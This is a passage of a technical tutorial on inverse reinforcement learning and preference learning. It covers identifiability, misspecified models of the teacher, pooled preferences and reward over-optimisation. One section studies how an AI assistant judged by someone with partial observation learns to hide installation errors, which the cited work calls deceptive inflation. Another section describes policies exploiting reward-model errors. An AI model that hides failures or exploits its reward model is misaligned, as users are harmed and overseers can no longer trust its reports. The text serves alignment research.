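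*Changing the scale.* Doubling every reward does not change the best route. A learner can infer the scale from a teacher who makes mistakes, but only if it knows $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the values of two routes from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the teacher's chance of picking the better one from 73% to 88%.

*Potential-based shaping.* Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

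$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the pavement route passes a corner shop. The trip to the shop earns −4 and the trip from the shop to the door earns 6, for a total of 2. If the shop has a potential of 7 and everywhere else has 0, the two trips earn 3 and −1, and the total is still 2. The ranking of routes doesn't change, because any route that enters the shop gains 7 and loses 7 on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. But someone reading the new rewards would conclude that the teacher likes visiting the shop and dislikes delivering parcels.

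This guarantee holds only if the reward depends on the state the robot actually reaches. If the learner stores the 3 points as a reward for turning left at the depot, the potentials no longer cancel once the left turn leads somewhere else, just as the clone's reward failed when the council rebuilt the paths.

### What a second environment adds

A soft-optimal teacher reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how costly it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards consistent with such a teacher are exactly

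$$R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

where $v$ is any function of the state. The unknown $A$ has gone, because $\alpha \log \pi$ takes its place, but one free number per state remains. In a town with 1,000 two-way junctions, the reward function has 2,000 values and the policy supplies 1,000 probabilities, which leaves 1,000 values undetermined. Setting $v$ to zero gives the clone's reward from the equivalence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved. The demonstrations support that reward no better than any other member of the family.

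A second environment can reveal $v$. At the fork in the earlier example, the teacher turned left towards the door 95% of the time and right towards the pond 5% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, this means that turning left is worth about 3 points more. Let $x$ be how much the teacher prefers the left turn for its own sake, and $y$ how much they prefer the door to the pond. The first set of trips shows only that $x + y = 3$. Then the council swaps the paths, so the left turn leads to the pond and is worth $x - y$ more than the right. If the teacher now turns left 5% of the time, $x - y = -3$, so $x = 0$ and $y = 3$, and the teacher cares about the door. If the teacher still turns left 95% of the time, $x = 3$ and $y = 0$, and the teacher just likes turning left.

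Cao and colleagues prove in general that the behaviour of two soft-optimal teachers with the same reward function determines that function up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

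Different discount factors work because an impatient teacher gives less weight to later rewards. If $x = 0$ and $y = 3$, and the door is one step further on, a teacher with $\gamma = 0.9$ values the left turn at 2.7 and one with $\gamma = 0.5$ values it at 1.5. The learner can solve for $x$ and $y$ from these two values. But if the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the values would be 2.70 and 2.67, and an error of 0.01 in their difference would change the estimate of $y$ by 1. Cao and colleagues warn that nearly identical environments make the answer unstable in this way.

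A deadline can also help identify the teacher's reward. With one step left, the teacher considers only the immediate reward (plus any known final reward). With two steps left, the teacher also considers what the next step offers. Cao and colleagues show that watching the policy change as time runs out can identify a reward that stays the same at every step, if the teacher can reach every state after the same number of steps and the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

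All these results assume that the learner knows $\alpha$, the discount factors and the environments, and has estimated the teacher's policy accurately.

### What comparisons add

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains unknown about the reward after unlimited data of several kinds. Comparisons can reveal how the reward for an action divides among its random outcomes, which demonstrations can't.

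In the drawbridge example, a teacher who has to choose before seeing the bridge behaves as if it were worth 5, the average of 10 when it is down and 0 when it is up. Demonstrations would look the same if the bridge were worth 5 in either position, or 0 when down and 10 when up. Suppose engineers then keep the bridge down 90% of the time. The bridge is now worth 9 on average, but its average would be 5 or 1 under the two wrong rewards, so a robot that learned either of them stays on the road, which is worth 6. A single comparison by the teacher between a trip over the lowered bridge and a trip when it was raised would show which reward is correct.

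Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data don't determine how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, then for any average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities change in a new environment, some reward function that fits the data produces them. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome. A reward that depends only on the state and action avoids this ambiguity but still has the shaping problem. Zhao and colleagues obtain guarantees for transferring a learned reward, but only to an environment similar to the original.

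Comparisons from a Boltzmann teacher with known $\beta$ determine the reward of every possible transition if the clips compared can start anywhere and have any length. If the teacher compares only whole trips from the start, some reward shaping remains undetected.

A teacher who never makes a mistake reveals less than one who sometimes does. An error-free teacher ranks the lowered bridge (10) above the road (6) and the road above the raised bridge (0). The ranking would be the same if the lowered bridge were worth 14, but an even chance of either bridge position would then average 7 instead of 5 and beat the road. A Boltzmann teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the road over the lowered bridge 1.8% of the time if the lowered bridge is worth 10 and 0.03% of the time if it is worth 14, so enough comparisons would show which value is right. An error-free teacher could show this only by comparing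 gambles, such as the road against that even chance. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result for error-prone teachers relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. Real people's mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann rule closely enough for their choices to reveal these values.

### Which ambiguities matter

| What the learner may get wrong | Evidence that leaves it open | Same environment | New environment |
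|---|---|---|---|
| A constant added at every step | Trips of equal length | Harmless | Matters if trip lengths vary |
| The scale of all rewards | An error-free teacher, or unknown $\beta$ | Harmless if the learner optimises fully | Harmless if the learner optimises fully |
| Shaping that depends on the state reached | Demonstrations, comparisons of whole trips | Harmless | Harmless unless the discount factor changes |
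| Shaping stored as a reward for an action | Demonstrations | Harmless | Matters if actions lead elsewhere |
| How reward divides among random outcomes | Demonstrations | Harmless | Matters if the probabilities change |
| How bad the rejected options are | Error-free demonstrations | Harmless | Matters if the usual option gets worse |
| The size of the gaps between trips | Error-free comparisons | Matters if outcomes are random | Matters if outcomes are random |
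| Rewards in places nobody could reach | Demonstrations, comparisons | Harmless | Matters if the learner can now reach them |

When developers fix $\alpha$ in advance, the reward's scale matters even in the same environment, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\alpha$.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each reveals something the other doesn't. But within one environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. This agrees with Larian and colleagues' results on choosing which environments to teach in.

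### Preferences or irrationality?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the teacher turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner can be any rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

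Without assumptions about how the teacher's planner turns rewards into behaviour, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Observing the teacher in new environments doesn't help, since the planner can behave arbitrarily in those too.

The possible loss is large. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, a wrong choice can lose 2 points. A learner that knows nothing about the reward minimises its worst-case average loss by choosing at random, but that loss is still 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the teacher's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible loss.

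The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
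2. Several absurd pairs add only a line or two to the policy. One combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives 1 point for doing whatever the teacher does, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third gives −1 point for the same actions, with a planner that takes the worst action.
3. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

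They also show that reversing both parts of any pair gives a new pair that fits equally well and is about as simple. In the three-route example, a teacher with rewards −2, −1 and 0 and $\beta = -1$ takes each route as often as a teacher with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$. The first teacher has the opposite preferences but tends to choose the routes it likes least.

The pair a sensible person would accept may also be much more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture with only informal support. For example, a sensible account of human bias has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds in response to arguments. If the conjecture is false, the learner is only slightly better off, because the reversed pair would still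 be about as complex as the sensible one.

The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages with what seems a fair requirement, that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, have short programs.

They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that it can't derive from behaviour. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions.

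### Breaking the tie

Researchers usually assume that the teacher is nearly rational, as in the Boltzmann rule with a positive $\beta$. This rules out the reversed reward but not the second absurd pair, in which the teacher is perfectly rational and simply wants to do whatever they do. Ruling out that pair requires restricting the rewards, for instance to those that depend only on minutes and flowerbeds.

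The assumption of near-rationality also treats systematic mistakes as random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Random error can't explain why people underestimate how long such tasks take much more often than they overestimate it.

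Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve teachers in random 14 by 14 grid worlds. Six made no random errors: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two that overvalued immediate rewards, one aware of this and one not. The other six had the same traits plus Boltzmann noise. For each teacher, the learner received 8,000 demonstrated policies. One method used 7,000 of these, with the rewards known, to train a neural network to imitate the teacher's planning, then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

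A second method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the teacher's behaviour. The table gives the average reward that a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Teachers without noise | Teachers with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
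| Network, assuming an optimal teacher | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann teacher | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, planner learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner with a fixed near-optimal model | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one. When the second method skipped its initial training on optimal behaviour, the score fell to about 3%, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for the teachers without noise, where the exact planner was clearly best, but on the noisy teachers the exact planner scored about half as much as the learned one.

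Learning biases this way replaces one assumption with two others. Someone has to know what the teacher wanted in the training tasks, and the teacher has to plan the same way in the new ones. Shah and colleagues call this second assumption strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks. They tested only simulated teachers.

A learner that knows a teacher's bias can use it to infer the teacher's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from the move which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell.

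The learner can also use other kinds of evidence, such as comparisons. A teacher who drives along the pavement out of habit might still say, when shown both trips, that the short cut was better. If so, at least one of the two choices was a poor guide to the teacher's wishes. But a comparison is behaviour too, so the learner needs an assumption about which kind of choice is more trustworthy.

### Teachers with known shortfalls

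Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that someone can state, for each teacher $k$, an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that teacher's return falls short of the best possible. They do not assume an optimal teacher or a rule for how teachers make mistakes. Each teacher rules out every reward function under which their shortfall would exceed their limit, and the feasible set contains the reward functions that remain.

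Suppose two delivery teachers each choose a route at most 1 point worse than the best one. The first takes the pavement, worth 2, instead of the short cut, worth $5 - w$. The short cut can be at most 1 point better, so $w$ is at least 2. The second takes the short cut during the roadworks, when the pavement is worth −10, so $w$ is at most 16. If the limit were 5 points instead of 1, the range would widen from 2 to 16 to −2 to 20, and the learner couldn't tell whether crossing flowers is bad. If the limit is too small, the set of possible rewards may exclude the true one.

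More teachers can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. They then prove that a new teacher strictly shrinks the set if

$$\varepsilon' < \frac{m}{|Z|}$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the new teacher's limit, $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier teachers visited, and $m$ is the share of time the new teacher spends outside them. If earlier teachers visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.004. This is sufficient but not necessary, so a looser limit may also work.

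They give two bounds on how wrong the surviving rewards can be. The first is small if some mixture of the teachers behaves almost optimally. The second doesn't need a near-optimal teacher, but for every seriously wrong reward, the optimal policy must still outperform some teacher under that reward, by nearly the declared limit or more. This condition is hard to meet. If a wrong reward function gives reward only for crossing flowerbeds, an optimal policy that never crosses one gets no reward and can't outperform any teacher. The bound then holds only if it is loose enough to allow that reward function.

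Even a perfect result would only recover the feasible set of an optimal teacher, which still includes a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward under which the teachers beat a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. Their experiments measure the quality of the selected reward, not the size of the feasible set. They used 20 by 20 grid worlds with 20 portals, and each teacher knew how to use only some of the portals correctly. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the selected reward, where 0 is ideal.

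| Teachers | Method | 1 teacher | 20 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, no teacher was close to optimal, but together they covered all the portals. The maximum-entropy method hardly improved, because it treats what most teachers do as evidence of what is good, and most teachers misused any given portal.

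They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using up to five simulated teachers, each able to use one of five tools. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one teacher and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

In practice, the limits may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the learner's performance on validation tasks. That check requires some independent way to recognise good behaviour, so the learner again depends on information that the demonstrations don't contain.

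## When the model of the teacher is wrong

Behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, so every learner that infers a reward assumes something about how the teacher chooses. These assumptions are much simpler than the way people actually choose. Some wrong assumptions are harmless, but others lead the learner to infer the opposite of what the teacher prefers.

### Options the teacher did not have

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainer packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to show what happens when the learner is wrong about the choice set, meaning the options the teacher chose between.

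The delivery example raised the same problem. If the teacher thought the park was shut, their choice of the pavement is no evidence of their preferences about the park.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong choice set in four small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated teacher demonstrated the best trip in its own choice set, and the learner inferred the reward using a different set. The table shows how much reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the teacher's real options. A negative number means the learner did better with the wrong set.

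| Could the teacher have shown the best trip? | Learner's assumed set | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than the teacher's | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger than the teacher's | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger than the teacher's | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The first two figures are exact opposites because swapping the two sets in one case produces the other. The median loss was zero in every row, so the last average reflects a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

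The learner's inference goes badly wrong when the teacher's choice is the worst of the options the learner assumes the teacher had. In one example, the teacher could choose only between two long trips through lava and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed that shorter trips with less lava were also available, so it concluded that the teacher wanted long trips and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. A set that includes everything the teacher could have done usually includes something worse than what the teacher did, so the learner is less likely to infer the reverse of the truth. The learner still lost 0.666 in a fifth grid world, where the teacher considered only trips that ended at the goal but the learner's set also included one that avoided the lava altogether.

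If the teacher does something that the learner's model rules out, the learner can at least detect that the model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

### The wrong β, and mistakes that are not random

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model of the teacher are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward, and by their stronger standard if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

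| What the learner assumes | Finds the right best policies | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher is always optimal | Only if this is true and the teacher shows every optimal action | Not guaranteed, even if this is true |
| The teacher follows the Boltzmann rule | If the teacher takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | If only β is wrong |
| The teacher is soft-optimal | No simple condition | If only α is wrong |

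A single wrong value of β is the least worrying error because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The scale still matters if developers have already fixed α or want to combine this evidence with evidence of another kind.

Systematic bias is more serious. Suppose the teacher values the routes at 2, 1 and 0 but takes them on 50%, 10% and 40% of trips, out of an old habit of going through the park. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule correctly ranks the pavement first but wrongly ranks the park second. If the pavement closes, it chooses the park, the teacher's least favourite route. If the habit made the park the most common route, the learner would rank it first, and more data would only make the learner more confident in that mistake.

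None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors of this kind would cause only small errors in the ranking, but two years later they proved that the resulting errors can be large.

For example, the robot can go straight to the door, a trip worth 0, or stop at the shop first. The learner infers from the teacher's behaviour that stopping at the shop is worth 1 point more, and assumes a discount factor of 0.91. If $r_1$ is the reward for reaching the shop and $r_2$ the reward for going on to the door, any pair with $r_1 + 0.91\,r_2 = 1$ fits, including 1 and 0, or −181 and 200.

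If the robot plans with the teacher's real discount factor, 0.90, the first pair still makes the shop trip 1 point better, but the second makes it 1 point worse. If the learner had known this factor, every pair that fitted would have ranked the two trips correctly.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking and 0.5 means roughly unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same holds for errors about where actions lead. Small errors in estimating the teacher's policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the teacher takes two routes almost equally often, a slight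 miscount can reverse the inferred preference between them.

These are worst-case results. A learner that favours modest rewards would reject the pair −181 and 200. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards might help, provided the true one remains among them. They also recommend inspecting learned rewards before using them, adding other kinds of evidence, and using optimisers that allow for errors in the reward.

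### A teacher who is still learning

The Boltzmann rule assumes that the teacher knows what each option is worth but sometimes chooses a worse one by mistake. But people often have to try things to find out whether they like them.

Suppose a teacher knows that the pavement gives a good trip half the time. The short cut gives a good trip 80% of the time, but the teacher doesn't know this and tries it once. If that trip goes badly, which has a 20% chance of happening, a teacher who always picks whatever has done best so far never takes the short cut again. The learner sees one trip on the short cut and hundreds on the pavement, and concludes that the teacher prefers the pavement.

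*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in a simple repeated choice. In each round, the teacher suggests one of several options, the robot picks that option or another, and the teacher sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions.

If the teacher already knows the rewards and suggests the best option most often, the robot can pick whatever the teacher has suggested most, and its total expected loss will stay below a fixed limit however long this continues. If the teacher is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently, because the teacher's suggestion and the robot's pick can settle on the same poor option, after which neither tries anything else.

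The experiments tested robots with five simulated learners, using four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward when it had the right model of how the teacher learned, and when it assumed an informed teacher who sometimes made mistakes.

| How the simulated teacher learns | Right model | Assumes an informed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has done best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
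| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a published model of human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the teacher was informed, its help was worse than no help in four cases out of five. The nearly optimal learner had little to gain from help, and the robot's training was only approximate.

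Chan and colleagues also had the learner infer the rewards from just five choices. For three of the five simulated teachers, a learner that modelled the teacher as informed ended up giving the true rewards a lower probability density than it had initially, so on average it would have done better to ignore the teacher.

The teacher who switches after every failure does poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because each suggestion shows whether the last trip went well. The robot therefore needs to know at least roughly how the teacher learns. In these simulations, a robot trained to help the first teacher in the table also helped the next three.

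In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can infer by watching a teacher without intervening. They first assume only that the teacher's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The learner can then do almost as well as the teacher by predicting that the teacher's latest action is the best one. It can't do more than this in general, because such a teacher may reveal no more about the rejected options than an error-free teacher does.

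If the teacher follows the Boltzmann rule with reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards, the learner can treat the teacher as if it had known the rewards all along. The learner counts how often the teacher takes each action and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of these frequencies. If the teacher learns fast enough, its early mistakes become a small share of the data, and observing a hundred times as many choices cuts the average error roughly tenfold.

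This requires knowing β, and the bound on the error grows as the teacher's rarest choice becomes rarer. In the three-route example, the bound is at least twelve times as large for β = 3 as for β = 1, because the more reliable teacher hardly ever takes the park route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report no experiments and point out that the Boltzmann rule is a poor model of people's limited ability to estimate rewards.

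### A judge who sees only part of what happened

A teacher who compares two attempts may not see everything the learner did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure.

Suppose an installation works 40% of the time. A success is worth 5 to the user and a failure is worth −5, or −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. A judge who sees a blank log thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the judge values the log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

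| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installs and shows any errors | −1 | −1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | −1.6 | 1.28 |

Training on this judge's comparisons favours the third policy, which is the worst for the user. Each time an installation fails, hiding the error raises the judge's estimate from −5 to −1.2. Hiding the error would lower the estimate only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure behind a blank log above 83%.

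Lang and colleagues generalise the example by assuming that the judge forms a belief about what happened and follows the Boltzmann rule using the average return under that belief. If the same events always look the same to the judge, preference training with unlimited data maximises

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

where $G$ is the true return, $o(\tau)$ is what the judge sees of trajectory $\tau$, and $B$ is the judge's belief about which trajectory produced it. So the learner optimises how good its behaviour looks to the judge.

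Lang and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimised for the approval of a judge who sees only part of its behaviour, and the result is not truly optimal, the policy has at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that it makes the judge overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, for example by hiding errors. *Overjustification* means that it performs worse in order to correct an unfairly low impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. Neither requires intent on the learner's part. In an early case they cite, human evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

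One remedy is to include the judge's belief in the model, if developers know it. This sometimes recovers the true return, up to a constant, but not in the installation example. There, the judge's value for a blank log is 0.8 times the value of leaving the system alone plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure. A result of −1.2 is consistent with values of 0 and −6, but also with −1.5 and 0, which would make hiding a failure harmless. More comparisons can't settle which pair is right, but a log that always recorded failed installations would. Small experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that modelling what the judge sees can still improve the policy.

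### Many teachers, one reward

Developers often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model. Information the model doesn't receive, such as who made each comparison, is called *hidden context*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses the problem this creates.

Suppose five people share the delivery robot. Three of them rank the pavement first, the main road second and the park third. The other two rank the main road first, the park second and the pavement third. Nobody makes mistakes, and every pair of routes comes up equally often.

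| | Wins against pavement | Wins against main road | Wins against park | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Main road | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Park | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 | 0 |

The reward model puts the main road first, although three people out of five prefer the pavement to it. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero shows why. For every option $i$, the fitted rewards must satisfy

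$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j)$$

where $P(i \succ j)$ is the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$. The left side is larger for options with higher fitted rewards, so the model ranks the options by their total share of wins. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*.

The main road may well be a fair compromise, but nobody chose this voting rule, and the result depends on which options the developers include. Without the park, the pavement would beat the main road by 60% to 40% and become the robot's choice. The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. If two of the five were allergic to something on the main road, their comparisons would look the same as if they mildly disliked that route.

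*Distributional Preference Learning* addresses this problem by predicting a range of possible rewards for each option instead of one number. A wide range is a sign to developers that people disagree or that relevant information is missing, but it doesn't determine whose preference should take priority.

### Why optimising a reward magnifies its errors

The optimisation stage of preference training can turn a small error in the reward model into a large error in the policy. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$, so scoring an answer 5 points too high adds an unwarranted factor of $e^{5/\alpha}$, which is about 150 for α = 1 and 22,000 for α = 0.5.

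Suppose half of a model's answers are good, worth 1, and nearly all the rest are poor, worth 0. One in a thousand is badly flawed, worth −2, but the reward model was trained on hardly any such answers and scores them at 3.

| | Good | Poor | Flawed | Average score from the reward model | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| α = 2 | 0.621 | 0.376 | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
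| α = 1 | 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.011 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.804 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.384 | 0.014 | 0.603 | 2.19 | −0.82 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, but the true average peaks and then falls below where it started. This is *over-optimisation*.

Cloning does not select for such errors. A clone of the reference policy would give flawed answers a probability near 0.001, and even if it made them ten times too common, it would lose only about 0.02 points. This protection disappears if someone optimises the clone's implied reward with a smaller α, because this also magnifies the clone's errors.

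*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models. Since measuring people's true preferences accurately takes a great many labels, the experiments used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of people. Other reward models learned from its labels, and it then served as the measure of true reward. Over-optimisation appeared both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

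$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times larger, so the KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the policy gains most at a divergence of 7.4 and has lost the whole gain by 55.

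Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

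Developers can't yet use these curves to calculate from the size of their dataset how far it is safe to optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore have to check the policy against fresh judgements during training.

### Copying or inferring

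The same fault in a teacher affects a clone differently from a learner that infers a reward and optimises it.

| Fault | Clone | Learner that infers and optimises |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher overlooked an option | Overlooks it too | May conclude that the teacher dislikes it |
| The teacher has a bad habit | Copies the habit | Treats the habit as a preference and applies it in new places |
| The teacher is still learning | Copies the early mistakes | Takes the early mistakes as evidence of what the teacher wants |
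| The judge sees only part | Unaffected, since it copies what the teacher did | Learns what looks good |
| Teachers disagree | Mixes their behaviour | Favours the option with the most wins |

A clone usually fails in milder and more predictable ways than a learner that optimises inferred preferences, but it is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Copying is therefore preferable when the demonstrations are good enough and the learner will work in conditions like those in which they were recorded. Inference is more useful when conditions will change, or when people can judge a task better than they can perform it. Even then, it works best if the judges see the outcome, their mistakes are close to random, and the developers stop optimising early.

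Sometimes both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable, for instance because the task is too hard for its supervisors. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) studies this case, using people working under time pressure and language models that simulate weak supervisors. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy to prevent over-optimisation, but that penalty also preserves the mistakes the policy learned from bad demonstrations.

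The proposed alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations. The fine-tuned model writes an alternative to a demonstration, and a supervisor chooses which of the two stays in the training set. Developers then fine-tune the original model on the revised set and repeat the process. This outperformed DPO with both the simulated and the human supervisors.

Comparisons by a fallible supervisor can still improve the demonstrations. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct, the model's alternatives are correct equally often and independently, and the supervisor picks the correct one 75% of the time when only one is correct. Both are correct in 36% of cases and exactly one is in 48%, so the share of correct demonstrations rises to 36% + 0.75 × 48% = 72%. If the supervisor guesses, the share stays at 60%. A wrong judgement spoils at most one training example,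 whereas a reward model can apply the same mistake to every answer it scores.

The method still needs the model to propose reasonable alternatives. If only 40% of those alternatives are correct, the supervisor has to pick correctly more than 69% of the time, or the revised demonstrations will be worse than the originals.

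## Games in which the learner acts while it infers

The methods described so far infer a reward function and then optimise it. Restricting the learner to this order can lower the reward achieved, even when its model of the teacher is correct.

In the roadworks example, a learner that thinks $w = 4$ and $w = 400$ equally likely takes the pavement, which scores −10. Suppose it could first message the teacher, losing 1 point for the interruption. It would then take the short cut and score 1 if the answer is 4, or take the pavement and score −10 if the answer is 400. The average, including the lost point, is −5.5, which is 4.5 points better than not asking. To find this out, the learner has to plan its questions and its driving together.

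### One reward, two players

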